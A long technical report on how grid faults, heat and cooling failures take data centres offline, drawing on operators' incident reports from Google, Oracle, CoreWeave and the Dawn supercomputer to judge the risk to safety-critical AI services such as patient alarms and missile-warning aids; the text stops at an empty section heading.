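# Climate and Grid Stress as a Reliability Risk for Safety-Critical AI Services

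## How data centres stay powered and cooled, and what safety-critical AI needs from them

A safety-critical AI service is an AI system whose loss or error can lead to injury, death or a missed warning of serious danger. Examples include software that moves urgent scans to the front of a radiologist's list, watches hospital patients for signs of collapse, or helps military operators recognise a missile launch. These services run on servers in data centres, which range from a hospital's server room to a campus drawing a gigawatt. The servers need uninterrupted electricity and turn nearly all of it into heat, which pumps, fans and refrigeration machines have to carry out of the building. Heatwaves, droughts and grid faults can interrupt the power supply or the cooling, and therefore the service.

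It is hard to tell how large that risk is for AI in particular, because most documented outages hit general computing such as e-mail, payments and hospital records. The engineering literature also covers data centres in general, through standards, design studies and models, and does not examine how a medical or military AI service behaves during a failure.

### From the grid to the rack

*Toward Next-Generation AI Data Centers* (Lee, Wojda and colleagues, 2026) describes how electricity moves through a data centre. Electricity arrives at medium voltage, and a transformer steps it down to 480 volts in the United States or 400 in Europe and Asia. It then passes through the uninterruptible power supply (UPS), whose batteries or flywheels keep the servers running in an outage until generators start. Distribution units carry it to the racks, the cabinets that hold the servers. Power supplies in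 each rack convert it to 48-volt direct current, and regulators next to the chips reduce that to a volt or less.

A site built for high reliability commonly takes two feeds from the grid. Switchgear, the large switches and breakers near the entrance, connects the building to one source or another, and each rack has two separate power connections. Two feeds protect against a broken cable or a burnt-out transformer, but not against an outage of the regional grid that supplies both.

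A data centre's response to a power disturbance depends on how long it lasts. Server power supplies tolerate only very short dips in voltage. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla and Yogarathnam, 2026) cites guidance that planners who do not know a site's settings should assume it will switch from the grid to its own backup, called a load transfer, if voltage drops below 70% of normal for 20 milliseconds. In the common "double-conversion" UPS, the servers' power always runs through the UPS electronics, so the change to battery leaves no gap. Some operators save energy by feeding the servers straight from the grid, in which case the UPS takes over within a few milliseconds when grid power fails. Batteries inside the rack, where fitted, last for tens of seconds.

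When grid power fails, an uninterruptible power supply (UPS) has to carry the load until the generators start. *SPARC* (Shreedhar, Vermeulen and colleagues, 2026), a study of how Europe's internet exchanges depend on the grid, collects the running times that standards and operators state. UPS batteries last 5 to 10 minutes, or 15 at most, while a rotary UPS, which couples a flywheel to a diesel engine, lasts only 10 to 30 seconds. Sources differ on how long the generators take to start. *Resiliency considerations with direct liquid cooling* (Davis and Bizo, 2023) allows up to a minute, while *Enhancing Data Center Low-Voltage Ride-Through* (Xie, Cui and Wierman, 2025) gives several minutes. A five-minute battery leaves time to retry a failed start if the generators need up to a minute, but may not if they need several.

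After that, the limit is fuel. The Uptime Institute, a company that certifies data centres, requires 12 hours of fuel at design load at all four of its levels. Shreedhar and colleagues point out that higher levels add spare equipment and separate paths but don't require a longer reserve. One very large operator states a reserve of 48 hours. Once the reserve runs out, a site depends on fuel deliveries, which a wide blackout can disrupt. In the Iberian blackout of April 2025, Spain's grid stayed down for 16 hours.

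Cheerla and Yogarathnam report that a site on generators typically has to run them for 20 to 30 minutes before it reconnects to the grid. A dip lasting a fraction of a second can therefore put a building on diesel for half an hour.

### Spare units and separate sites

Engineers describe spare equipment relative to N, the number of units the load needs. If a building needs four chillers, N+1 means five and 2N means two complete sets of four. With N+1, the building still has enough cooling after one chiller fails, but not if a second fails or if one fails while the spare is out of service for maintenance. Davis and Bizo define two stricter properties. A design is concurrently maintainable if staff can shut down any part of it for planned work without interrupting the servers. It is fault tolerant if an unplanned failure does not interrupt them either.

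Cloud companies also separate whole buildings. *Availability Zones*, a page from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, defines a zone as one or more data centres with independent and redundant power and networking. A region contains several zones, up to about 100 kilometres apart. Microsoft's *What are availability zones?* gives a similar distance and adds independent cooling. Zones have to be close enough to keep copies of data synchronised within a few milliseconds, but far enough apart that one local disaster does not strike two of them.

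AWS lists loss of utility power, water disruption, earthquakes, fires, tornadoes and floods among the events that should not affect two zones at once. The list omits heatwaves, which often cover far more than 100 kilometres. A grid collapse can also spread that far, so either event could lead to a common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several supposedly independent units. These pages also describe only what the sellers designed their systems to do, and only outage records can test whether the systems do it.

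### Where the heat goes

In an air-cooled hall, fans inside the servers pull cold air across the chips, and air handlers in the room transfer the heat to chilled water. This becomes less effective as racks get denser. Davis and Bizo classify racks above 20 kilowatts as high-power, and these may be expensive or impossible to cool with air. Dense AI racks therefore use cold plates, which are metal plates on the chips with coolant running through them. The plates typically remove 70 to 80% of a server's heat and air removes the rest, so most liquid-cooled halls also need working air handlers.

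The coolant flows from the plates to a coolant distribution unit, a heat exchanger with pumps that keeps the racks' loop separate from the building's water. ASME, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, describes N+1 as the usual arrangement for these units. The building's water then carries the heat to a chiller, a large refrigeration machine, or straight to equipment outdoors. Outdoors, a cooling tower removes heat by evaporating water, and a dry cooler by blowing air over a radiator.

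Whether a site needs chillers depends on how warm its coolant can be. Zhang, Masanet and Wang (2026), in *AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling*, simulated liquid cooling with weather data from 57 cities in 19 climate zones. With evaporative towers and coolant entering the rack at 33°C, every zone could do without chillers for at least 99.5% of the year. Dry coolers needed coolant at 49°C to achieve the same result. Operators commonly supply coolant at about 30°C, although Nvidia's Vera Rubin system accepts 45°C.

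These thresholds are useful for estimating energy bills but are a poor guide to heatwaves. Half a per cent of a year is about 44 hours, most likely the hottest ones, and the weather data describe typical years. An operator who left out the chillers because of such a figure could be short of cooling during a heatwave. Warm coolant also starts closer to the temperature at which chips slow down or switch off, which leaves less time if the flow stops.

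Evaporative cooling depends on a water supply. Zhang and colleagues estimate that it uses 0.38 to 2.63 litres for each kilowatt-hour the servers use, so servers drawing 100 megawatts would need between 0.9 and 6.3 million litres a day. Water use is highest in hot, dry climates. It can also be a large share of a town's supply, as in The Dalles, Oregon, where Google's data centres used 29% of the city's water in 2021. Dry coolers avoid this dependence, but they need warmer coolant or more help from chillers, so cooling depends more on outdoor temperature and the electricity supply.

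A brief power fault can do the most harm by stopping the cooling plant, which also runs on electricity. Davis and Bizo wrote in 2023 that most data centres put their servers on UPS power but, to save money, leave the cooling off it. When the grid fails, the servers keep producing heat, but the cooling stops until the generators are running. *EMT Modeling and Coordinated Mode-Transition Ride-Through Control of Modern Data Centers* (2026) models a similar design, in which the UPS can carry the servers and air handlers but the chiller and cooling-tower motors stay on the grid. Practice has changed since 2023 for the cooling equipment nearest the chips, and Uptime Institute now describes coolant distribution units as typically redundant and on UPS power. This backup keeps the coolant circulating but does not cool it.

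### Why dense racks leave little time

Take one tonne of water and let it warm by 10 degrees. Water absorbs about 4.19 kilojoules per kilogram for each degree, so the heat it takes up is

1,000 kg × 4.19 kJ × 10 ≈ 42 megajoules.

A 200-kilowatt rack produces 0.2 megajoules of heat every second, so it produces 42 megajoules in 210 seconds, or three and a half minutes. Such racks are already on the market. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 at 190 to 230 kilowatts. The same calculation for other racks gives a sense of how much has changed.

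| Rack | Heat output | Time for one tonne of water to warm by 10°C |
|---|---|---|
| Level of 2021, derived from Zhang and colleagues | about 7 kW | about 100 minutes |
| Vera Rubin NVL72, from Mughees and colleagues | 190–230 kW | 3 to 3.7 minutes |
| Next generation, from Lee and colleagues | 1,000 kW | 42 seconds |

A tonne of water per rack is a generous assumption, and the water helps only while pumps move it past the chips. Davis and Bizo estimate that if the coolant pumps lose power, servers with ordinary cold plates have seconds before they are affected, those with cold plates in which the coolant boils have 30 to 60 seconds, and those submerged in a tank of fluid have minutes. Once affected, the chips slow down, shut off or suffer damage. The estimate for ordinary cold plates is consistent with the heat a rack produces. In ten seconds, a 200-kilowatt rack produces 2 megajoules, enough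 to warm 48 kilograms of water by 10 degrees.

Operators can keep servers cool for a short time after a cooling failure by storing chilled water in a tank. A hall with 10 megawatts of servers would need roughly 143 tonnes to cover ten minutes at the same 10-degree rise. Wild (2026), in *Why the seconds after failure matter to data centre cooling*, reports simulations that support using tanks, run by Cundall, an engineering firm that sells this kind of modelling. With no tanks, and no UPS power for the cooling equipment, temperatures passed industry limits within seconds. UPS power for pumps and fans helped somewhat, and storage helped much more. The simulated temperatures came within 0.2°C of measurements from a power-loss test in October 2025, but that comparison concentrated on the storage tanks, so it lends less support to the result for a building without them.

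Restoring power does not always restore cooling. Wild describes a problem in Sydney, where the water returning from the servers was so hot that chillers built up too much pressure when they restarted and shut down again within minutes.

### Four routes to failure

Climate and grid stress can stop a data centre in four ways, and they leave different traces.

First, outside heat can exceed what the cooling system was designed for. Engineers size chillers, cooling towers and dry coolers for a maximum outdoor temperature, above which the equipment cannot remove all the heat. The cooling water warms gradually, so staff may have time to switch off less important servers.

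The second route is loss of power to the cooling plant, which can happen while the servers still have electricity. A tripped breaker or a failed switch is enough to cause it. A sustained dip in grid voltage can also stop the cooling, because it can make pump and fan motors stall, as Mughees and colleagues note. When racks are dense, loss of cooling power is the fastest of the four routes.

The third, loss of grid supply, puts the whole building on batteries and then generators. The danger points come when the generators start, when the cooling restarts and, many hours later, when the fuel runs out.

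The fourth risk is restricted water, which affects sites with evaporative towers but not those with dry coolers. The towers lose cooling capacity if a drought order, a burst main or a failed pumping station cuts the site's water supply.

All of these can end in the same alarm, a high temperature in the server hall, though the third does so only if the cooling fails to restart. Overheating therefore does not show that the weather was the cause. Cundall's simulated hall overheated within seconds of a power cut, without a heatwave. To blame the weather, an investigator needs to know the outdoor temperature at the time, the temperature the plant was designed for, and the order in which equipment failed. If a breaker trips on a 35°C afternoon at a site designed for 40°C, the breaker is the cause, although the heat may well have slowed the recovery. News reports of outages during heatwaves often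 lack the design temperature and the order of failures.

### Availability and the gap a service can bear

Availability is the share of time for which a service works. A year has 8,760 hours, so 99.9% availability allows 8.8 hours of downtime a year and 99.99% allows 53 minutes. Cloud companies sell services with availability guarantees. Microsoft promised 99.99% for virtual machines, which are rented slices of a server, with financial backing in its launch announcement, *Introducing Azure Availability Zones for resiliency and high availability*. Such a guarantee compensates the customer after a failure. It covers the virtual machine but not the AI service running on it, which may fail for other reasons.

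For safety, the total downtime in a year matters less than the longest single outage. When an imaging triage tool goes down, for example, radiologists go back to reading scans in order of arrival or by the urgency the referring doctor marked. A department can work this way for hours, but a patient with a bleed in the brain may wait longer, and the danger grows with the queue.

A patient alarm can tolerate much less downtime. If ordinary bedside monitors still sound their own alarms, nurses can probably cover a gap of some minutes with extra rounds. If the AI alarm has replaced them, the limit is close to the few minutes it takes for a patient whose heart has stopped to suffer brain damage. A failed alarm is also silent, just as a working one is when the patient is stable, so staff can only step in if something alerts them to the failure.

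A missile-warning aid has the strictest limit on downtime. A short-range missile can land within minutes of launch and an intercontinental one takes about half an hour, so a one-minute outage can take up much of the time available for a decision. Operators who rely on the aid to spot a launch can do without it for only seconds. If their radar displays keep working without it, losing the aid makes the warning slower or less certain, which is serious but manageable.

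These limits are rough estimates based on the tasks, and a real service needs a figure from the clinicians or commanders who would have to work without it. They still show that 99.99% availability is not a sufficient requirement, because the harm also depends on how long each outage lasts. A single 53-minute outage would be a nuisance for the triage tool and could be fatal with the alarm, while the same total spread over 3,000 gaps of about a second might harm neither. Service also usually takes longer to return than power, because servers have to restart and reload the AI model into memory before they can answer.

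### Training, live use and the evidence from ordinary outages

Not all AI computing needs this protection. Training, the long calculation that produces a model, can usually pause. Developers save checkpoints, which are copies of the partly trained model, and resume from the latest one after a failure. They have to plan for failures anyway, because a cluster with tens of thousands of processors is almost certain to lose some during training, as Davis (2025) observes in *AI embraces liquid cooling, but enterprise IT is slow to follow*. An outage costs money and erases the work done since the last checkpoint.

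Inference is the use of a finished model to answer requests. Mughees and colleagues note that operators generally cannot defer or interrupt individual requests without breaking their commitments on response time. This constraint applies to patient alarms, though not to work such as a program that rereads last month's scans overnight.

Davis explains that because training tolerates failures, its operators can avoid the awkward problem of giving liquid-cooled racks a second coolant path. That is sensible for training, but if a company later ran a hospital's alarm service in a hall built this way, the service would depend on a single coolant path, and the hospital might have no way of knowing.

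AI services depend on the same equipment as other computing, so records of general computing outages are good evidence of what breaks and fairly good evidence of how long repairs take. A failed breaker stops a pump regardless of what the servers are running, and cloud companies run AI alongside other workloads in the same regions.

Past outages are weaker evidence of how quickly AI data centres fail. Much of the record comes from air-cooled halls with low-power racks, where a minute without cooling is generally harmless. A dense AI rack can shut down in that time, so the record may understate the danger for AI. AI services may also be harder to move to another site, because a large model needs scarce processors to be free there. However, many medical AI models are small enough to run on a hospital's own server or inside the scanner, so a cloud outage need not affect them. The evidence is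 weakest on how server outages affect patients. An operator's outage report gives the hours that machines were down, but seldom records whether a clinician lost an AI tool during that time or had another way of doing the work.

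## How power and cooling faults shut data centres down, from operators' incident reports

After a serious outage, cloud companies often publish a report with a timeline and a list of what broke. Google published an especially detailed one about a fault on the Dutch grid in July 2026, which disrupted part of its europe-west4 region for 14 hours and 55 minutes. A separate company ran the building, which Google used for three products: VMware Engine (private clusters of virtual machines), Bare Metal Solution (rental of whole servers) and NetApp Volumes (file storage). All three are general computing products, and Google listed no AI product among those affected.

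### How a 3-millisecond dip shut a server hall

In its final report on Google Cloud's *Service Health* (2026), the company's status page, Google traced the outage to a 3-millisecond voltage drop at 1:24 a.m. Dutch time on 16 July. The drop lasted about a seventh of one cycle of the 50-hertz mains, much shorter than the 20-millisecond dip in the planning guidance that Cheerla and Yogarathnam cite. Google did not state how far the voltage fell.

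The building had two utility feeds, A and B. A fault upstream of both tripped their breakers, which left each side dependent on its own rotary UPS. Side B's unit took over without a gap, but failed electrical components prevented side A's from doing so.

Automatic switches then started to move side A's load, three rows of racks, onto feed B. Two rows transferred, but an overload breaker tripped on the third and the row lost all power. Google Cloud blamed a "load deployment discrepancy" that its engineers were still investigating, which probably means that the row held more equipment than one feed could supply. Such an error can stay hidden for years. If a row draws 120 kilowatts and the breaker on each feed can carry 100, each feed normally carries 60, and the overload occurs only when one feed fails and the other has to carry all 120.

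A fault in the cooling controls did far more damage than the loss of one row, which would have been a small outage on its own. The chillers kept their power, but their controller went offline during the power dip and never signalled the water pumps to restart. With no water flowing, the chillers shut down. Construction work had put the building's second cooling source out of service, as the operator knew, so a single failure was enough to stop the cooling.

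Monitoring of the storage machines raised a high-temperature alert eight minutes after the dip, but Google says its engineers learned of the rising temperature in the hall only after 80 minutes. By then some network switches had passed 60°C and the storage machines had shut themselves down. The air in the hall reached 44°C, above the safe limit for the machines, two hours and five minutes after the dip. Staff did not finish switching off everything they could reach until three and a half hours after the dip.

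Cooling returned after four hours and 41 minutes, once technicians had switched the pumps to manual control. They also connected a portable UPS to the chiller controllers. If the controllers had already had a working battery, the cooling would probably have kept running through the dip, and the outage might have been limited to one row.

Restoring the computers took longer than restoring the cooling. A technician had to restart some of the equipment and reached the site more than six hours after the dip. Google Cloud reported that the disruption ended ten and a half hours after the cooling recovered. A hospital that planned for an outage only as long as the pump repair would have prepared for about a third of its actual length.

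Dense AI racks would have shut down long before an alert at 80 minutes, leaving staff no chance to choose which machines to stop first. Google's planned fixes include earlier temperature alerts and a faster automatic shutdown, which would protect the hardware but would not keep a service running.

Google did not name weather as a cause. Outdoor heat is unlikely given the time of day, but a storm could have caused the grid fault, which Google did not explain.

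### Electrical faults at other sites

Google's site in Columbus, Ohio, lost grid power on 29 March 2025, and the servers went down because the UPS batteries failed. According to Google's incident report, engineers bypassed the UPS and supplied the site from generators about two hours later. The disruption lasted six hours and ten minutes. A two-day diesel reserve would have made no difference, because the failure was in the batteries, which only had to supply power for a few minutes.

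A fault inside the building can have the same effect as one on the grid. In October 2024 an arc flash, a violent electrical discharge through the air, struck a power distribution unit at a Google data centre in Frankfurt, cutting part of the power and weakening the cooling. Google Cloud's *Service Health* (2024) records that engineers learned of failing virtual machines after 17 minutes and shut equipment down two hours and 21 minutes after the flash. The disruption lasted seven hours and 39 minutes.

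The Frankfurt outage also affected Vertex AI Batch Prediction, which runs a machine-learning model over a stored set of inputs. A small percentage of customers saw errors for almost four hours, though batch work can usually wait. The fault also exposed a misconfigured access-control system, which caused errors in the region's other zones even though their power and cooling were working.

CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out processors mainly for AI, had a cooling failure in its US-EAST-15A zone on 20 November 2026. In its first notice, reproduced on outages.live's page *CoreWeave* (2026), the company wrote that it had powered down some computing capacity to reduce heat, had received reports of storage disruption, and was working with the building's operator. The affected components included its inference service.

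This is more relevant to safety-critical AI than anything at the Dutch site, because customers buy inference to get live answers. However, the notice came within minutes of the start and gave no cause, temperature or end time. It did not mention the weather, but a heatwave in the eastern United States would be unusual in late November. It also did not identify any customers, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of them ran a medical or military service there.

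According to outages.live, an earlier power incident in the same zone also affected inference and was open for twelve days, from 22 October to 3 November. Some or most customers may have had service for much of that time, but a customer who moved a service back to the zone in early November would have faced the cooling failure less than three weeks later.

### Outages in extreme heat

On 19 July 2022 the United Kingdom passed 40°C for the first time, and both Oracle and Google lost servers in London. Oracle's outage is the clearest case of outside heat as the cause, because Oracle attributed it to two cooler units that failed when they had to "operate above their design limits", according to a status summary quoted in IT Pro's *Google and Oracle data centres hit by issues amidst hottest ever UK day*. After the units failed, some servers went into protective shutdown.

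Several redundant cooling units at a Google data centre failed at once. According to Google Cloud's *Service Health* (2022), engineers received an alert about two cooling systems at 14:33 London time. They spent three and a half hours trying to reduce the heat, then cut power to the data centre, which held about 35% of the virtual machines in its zone. Technicians repaired the cooling by 22:13. Most services returned about 14 hours later, and the last virtual machines returned early on 21 July.

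Google attributed the outage to the cooling failures "combined with the extraordinarily high outside temperatures". It did not explain why the cooling failed, as the trade magazine Computing noted. Heat is a likely common cause, because two units failed on the hottest day on record while Oracle's coolers also failed in the same city. A shared control fault or poor maintenance could also have contributed, but only Google could check.

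Engineers accidentally made the outage worse by steering internal traffic away from all three zones in the region instead of only the hot one, and took about six hours to correct the error. During that time customers could not read some files, even where a working machine held a copy. An old placement rule had also allowed both copies of certain files to depend on the same data centre. Of the databases that ran mainly in the hot zone and that customers had set up to survive its loss, 31% could not switch to another zone. Outages at AWS in Virginia in May 2026 and at Google in London that October tested failover again.

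In its report on the 2022 outage, Google Cloud listed Vertex AI Online Prediction, which uses customers' models to answer live requests, among the affected services. The outage therefore affected AI inference as well as general computing, though Google Cloud did not connect it to any safety-critical use in the report.

Google shut down 42% of the region's "preemptible" virtual machines, which customers rent cheaply because Google can take them back, before it cut the power. TechRadar's *Oracle and Google data centers taken down by UK heatwave* quotes Oracle's first alert, which described a similar step, turning off "non-critical hardware". Shutting down some servers is sensible because it leaves less heat to remove. But the operator decides what is critical, usually without knowing what the customer's software does, so a hospital that runs an alarm service on preemptible machines could lose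 it first.

The University of Birmingham had shut down its research computers a day earlier. In the blog post *BEAR*, Sandys, the head of the service, described how staff spent the day trying to help the cooling system and keep at least the essential services running. They gave up in the late afternoon because the night would not be cool enough for the plant to recover. The heat exceeded the building's design specification, but Sandys defended the decision not to pay for more protection on the grounds that the centre had lost about 36 hours in four years. That is roughly 99.9% availability, which is reasonable for research that can wait.

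### What happened to Dawn

Dawn, an AI supercomputer at the University of Cambridge, went down on 27 June 2026, and users regained full access on 6 July. It looks like the best example of heat stopping an AI machine, but the public evidence for the cause is limited. The dates come from *Too hot to compute* (2026), a blog post by OpenWeather, which sells weather data to customers including data centres. OpenWeather wrote that the cooling "reportedly" failed to cope. Scientific Computing World's *Heatwave forces temporary shutdown of Cambridge's Dawn AI supercomputer* repeats a newspaper's account of "technical issues" at the data centre during the heat.

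*Extreme heat puts pressure on the electricity system* (Young, 2026) and OpenWeather both give a record June temperature of 37.7°C. OpenWeather adds that the Met Office confirmed the reading, from a site in neighbouring Norfolk, the day before Dawn stopped. Dawn's cooling depends on outdoor conditions. Legrand's *Decade of intelligent cooling with ColdLogik at Cambridge University*, a supplier's account, describes outdoor equipment that cools water by evaporation to a steady 21°C and a fully redundant loop that carries coolant to the racks. Spare pumps in the loop would not help if the outdoor equipment could no longer cool the water to that temperature.

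Another possible cause is the replacement of the building's power and cooling equipment. University of Cambridge's *West Cambridge Data Centre Upgrade and Planned Disruption June 2025*, a maintenance page last updated in March 2026, lists this work as due to run until December 2026, so it was still under way when the heatwave arrived. The building had also had earlier problems without record temperatures. It briefly lost all power during electrical tests, according to University of Cambridge's *CSD3 Full Maintenance 27th March 2025* (2025), and Dawn was still down the following evening. In August 2025 a chiller failed, and staff took two weeks to close the incident.

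A second chiller had a high-pressure fault, according to one entry in the August log. Chillers develop high pressure when they cannot shed heat fast enough. A hot day can cause this, but so can a dirty heat exchanger or a broken fan. In December 2025 the University of Cambridge described new cooling pipework that would remove some single points of failure, so the plant had at least some until then.

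Heat probably contributed to the 2026 outage, given the timing, but only the university's own account of the failure could establish heat as the cause.

Researchers who use Dawn for work such as cancer vaccine design and climate modelling lost access for more than a week. OpenWeather reported that the researchers lost no data and would not have to repeat paused jobs. The outage is good evidence that an AI data centre can be down for nine days. It is of little use for judging harm to patients or the public, because nobody was waiting on Dawn for an urgent answer.

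Cooling plants also fail in winter. In late July 2026, the middle of the southern winter, faults in two of three chillers at a data centre in Auckland left New Zealand's national research computers without enough cooling. According to the service notices in NeSI's *HPC and RDC down* (2026), everything stayed off while staff looked for the cause. Some summer outages also have causes other than heat. The University of Birmingham's *Understanding recent BlueBEAR service disruptions* (2026) attributes some of the university's interruptions in the summer of 2026 to high temperatures and others to urgent security updates.

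### The outages side by side

| Outage | Computing affected | Trigger | Protection that failed | Duration | Was weather the cause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Netherlands, July 2026 | General | 3-millisecond voltage drop on both feeds | One backup unit, one row's transfer to the other feed, and the chiller controls, with spare cooling out of service | 14 h 55 min | None named |
| Google, Ohio, March 2025 | General | Loss of grid power | UPS batteries | 6 h 10 min | None named |
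| Google, Frankfurt, October 2024 | General, with some AI batch jobs | Arc flash in the building | Power distribution, then cooling | 7 h 39 min | No |
| CoreWeave, November 2026 | Sold for AI, including inference | Cooling fault | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Google, London, July 2022 | General, with some AI inference | Cooling failure in record heat | Several redundant cooling systems | 18 h 23 min for most services, 35 h 15 min for the last | Contributed |
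| Oracle, London, July 2022 | General | Heat above design limits | Two cooler units | Not given | Yes |
| Dawn, Cambridge, June–July 2026 | AI research | Cooling trouble in record heat | Unknown | 9 days | Probably contributed |

Every outage in the table with a known duration lasted at least six hours, far longer than a patient alarm or a missile-warning aid can safely be offline. Such services need a second site or a fallback, however good the first site is.

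### What operators choose to publish

Incident reports are strong evidence of how a failure happened. A company has little reason to invent an overloaded row or a controller without a working battery, since both are embarrassing, and the sequence of events in the Dutch report is physically consistent. The choice of "root cause" is more open to doubt. Google named the voltage drop and the tripping of the utility breakers as the root cause, which places the origin outside the building. But backup equipment is meant to handle such events, and side B's did so without interrupting power. To prevent a repeat, an engineer would start with the backup unit, the breaker and the chiller controls.

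The reported durations are also inexact. The Dutch total ends at 07:34 US Pacific time, but the timeline in the same report shows the last Bare Metal customers recovering at 08:42. For London in 2022, Google Cloud counted the 18 hours from when it cut the power, but some customers had already been getting errors for almost three hours. Early press coverage can be much less accurate. TechRadar reported that both companies recovered within a few hours.

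Incident reports can't show how often a voltage dip stops the cooling, because they record the failures but not the total number of dips. The Dutch report, for example, doesn't include the number of earlier dips the plant survived. Outsiders also rarely learn of near misses. If the spare cooling had been in service that night, the hall might have stayed cool, and outsiders might never have learned that a 3-millisecond dip could disable the chiller controller.

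Operators also differ in how much they publish. Google accounts for four of the seven outages in the table largely because it publishes long reports, so its share does not indicate whether its buildings fail more often than others. Oracle publicly explained its outage in only a few sentences. Companies that run buildings for cloud providers may publish nothing under their own names, as with the unnamed operator in the Netherlands. Comparing operators by their published outages would therefore make the more open ones look less reliable.

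Operators' incident reports almost never cover harm to the people who depend on a customer's service. Google Cloud counted 24 private clouds belonging to 20 customers, and nine Bare Metal customers, but did not describe what any of them ran. A private cloud could hold a retailer's stock list or a hospital's patient records, and the operator may not know which. Hospitals whose own server rooms failed have had to investigate whether anyone was harmed, because their staff were treating patients at the time.

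## Outages in 2026 that tested failover between sites

When a whole data centre stops, its customers depend on failover, which moves a service from failed equipment to working equipment elsewhere. In March 2026, drone strikes disabled several AWS sites in the Gulf. AWS lost part of a zone in Virginia in May after a cooling failure, and Google lost a London zone in October after a cable fault. Most of the affected computing was general-purpose. The companies listed a few AI products among the affected services, but neither named a medical or military AI service that stopped.

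### How the London site lost power

According to Google Cloud's (2026) final report on the outage of 20 October, the London site had two independent grid feeds, A and B, with complete duplicate power paths to the servers. Staff could also manually switch the site to a standby connection. UPS batteries provided about five minutes of power to give a bank of diesel generators time to start. Two industrial controllers, one active and one in reserve, were set up to detect a loss of grid power and start the generators.

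A routine generator test on 14 October revealed problems, and staff opened the breaker on feed B to make repairs. Feed A then carried the whole site. At 06:53 on 20 October an underground cable on the utility's network failed, and feed A lost power. Google did not say what damaged the cable or mention the weather.

The generators never started. Their controllers checked for grid power by measuring voltage on the utility's side of each feed's breaker, but did not check whether the breaker was open. Feed B was still live up to its open breaker, so the controllers registered a healthy supply, although none of that power could reach the building. This was a common-cause failure, because the reserve controller ran the same logic on the same sensors and produced the same error.

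Such a flaw can stay hidden for a long time because the logic usually works. If feed A fails while feed B's breaker is closed, feed B carries the load and the site needs no generators. If both feeds lose voltage, the controllers start the generators. The error appears only when one feed fails while the other is live but disconnected, as it may be during maintenance, so a test that cut both feeds would not have revealed it.

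Staff tried to transfer the load remotely, but the controllers blocked that too because of the voltage on feed B. Staff then turned to the standby connection. The batteries ran out before staff could finish, and the servers lost power at 07:00. The standby supply came on at 07:54 and reached the server halls at 08:20.

The halls were without power for 80 minutes, but the main disruption lasted six hours and eight minutes. As in the Dutch outage that July, restoring the computers took longer than repairing the building. The storage devices had lost power without warning, so engineers had to let them recover and check the data before restarting customers' machines. By 13:08, 99.5% of virtual machines were working. A small number of customer databases did not recover until 19:00, twelve hours after the outage began.

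Google has since changed the controllers to check both voltage and breaker position. Its new emergency procedure includes starting the generators by hand before the batteries run out, which could have prevented the outage. Staff practise the procedure twice a shift.

### Why the other zones suffered too

Google's London region has three zones, and the other two kept their power throughout. Google designs its regional services to survive the loss of one zone, but many of them failed or slowed down anyway.

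One reason was that automatic failover, which began at 07:09, filled the available capacity in the neighbouring zones with redirected work. Requests queued or returned errors, even for some customers who had nothing in the failed zone. Customers who rent virtual machines have to arrange their own failover, and for some who had done so it still failed, because they could not get capacity or had trouble copying the underlying storage. To reduce the load, engineers gave priority to customers who had reserved capacity in advance, so a hospital without a reservation could have been placed behind a retailer with one.

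The other reason was the control plane, the software that creates, moves and tracks customers' resources. Parts of it in the healthy zones relied on components in the failed zone, and requests to those components timed out. As a result, customers could not create, change or delete some resources, which failover often requires. Engineers eased the problem by routing requests away from the failed zone.

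Apigee X, which manages the traffic between a company's software and the programs that call on it, failed because two of its three data replicas were in the zone that lost power. Google intended to keep one replica in each zone, but a scheduling error had put two in the same one. Apigee needs two replicas to agree before it can work, so with only one left, the service returned errors for seven hours and 19 minutes, mostly in a small number of clusters. Google had encountered a similar weakness in London in 2022. It has now rearranged Apigee's replicas and plans to enforce their separation across zones.

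AlloyDB, a managed database that was supposed to switch to its copies automatically, had them in the right places but switched too late. Some databases waited up to 95 minutes for failover to begin because the notifications that trigger it arrived late. In about 4% of these databases, storage faults then stalled the failover, and engineers had to step in. A triage tool for scans could probably tolerate a 95-minute gap if radiologists were ready to work without it, but a patient alarm could not.

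Storage problems also delayed failover for Cloud SQL, another managed database. Failover began immediately, but it finished promptly only for databases whose Regional Persistent Disk, which keeps copies of data in two zones, was working. The equipment had failed in an unusual order that the disk's detection system did not handle properly. Most of the delayed databases were back by 09:00.

Bigtable, a database for very large collections of data, behaved as designed. If customers kept copies in several clusters and had turned on automatic routing, their traffic moved to healthy clusters. Customers with a single cluster in the failed zone lost service until it recovered. Google said the failover depended on the other clusters having enough capacity for the extra load. It did not publish switching times, so its report does not show whether Bigtable would have switched fast enough for an alarm.

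Results for other services were mixed.

| Google service | Use | Result in the London outage |
|---|---|---|
| Dataflow | Data processing | Sent new batch jobs to other zones within about a minute and lost no data, but sent a small number of jobs to the dead zone |
| Memorystore Redis, with replicas | Fast temporary storage | Switched automatically or ran with fewer copies; some instances needed repair afterwards, but customers could still use their data |
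| Kubernetes Engine | Running customers' software across groups of servers | Added servers in the healthy zones, but slowly and only as far as capacity allowed; final recovery took 7 h 34 min |
| BigQuery | Data analysis | Slow and failed jobs for about 5 h 9 min, because a vital component could not expand during failover |
| Looker | Business reporting | 45% of instances stopped responding; a restart cut this to 15%, but trouble in Kubernetes Engine pushed it back to 35% |

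Looker's relapse shows how hard it is for a customer to judge a service's resilience from that service's design alone. Looker depended on Kubernetes Engine and Cloud SQL, which were both having trouble failing over at the same time.

### AI and security products in the London reports

Google published a preliminary report on 22 October, a fuller one on 27 October and the final one on 4 November. All three list two AI products among those affected: Dialogflow CX, which companies use to build chatbots and telephone agents, and Speech-to-Text, which transcribes speech. They also list Google SecOps, which security teams use to spot and respond to intrusions.

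Only the 27 October version lists Vertex AI Prediction, which runs customers' models, among the products with unexpected failover trouble. Google left it out of the final report without explanation. The final report replaces the earlier summary with separate accounts of many products, so the omission could be a correction or just a result of the rewriting.

Google did not say how the outage affected the AI products or how long the effects lasted, so Speech-to-Text may have been unusable for hours or returned a few extra errors. SecOps is the closest of these products to a safety-critical monitoring service, since an attack could go unnoticed while it is down. Google did not say whether any customer missed an alert.

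Google Cloud's preliminary report also overstated how well failover worked. It listed AlloyDB among the services that "failed over" into nearby zones, without mentioning the 95-minute delays. The change in total duration, from six hours and ten minutes to six hours and eight, was trivial by comparison. Early reports can show that a site went down, but they are poor evidence of how well its backups worked.

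### The cooling failure in Virginia

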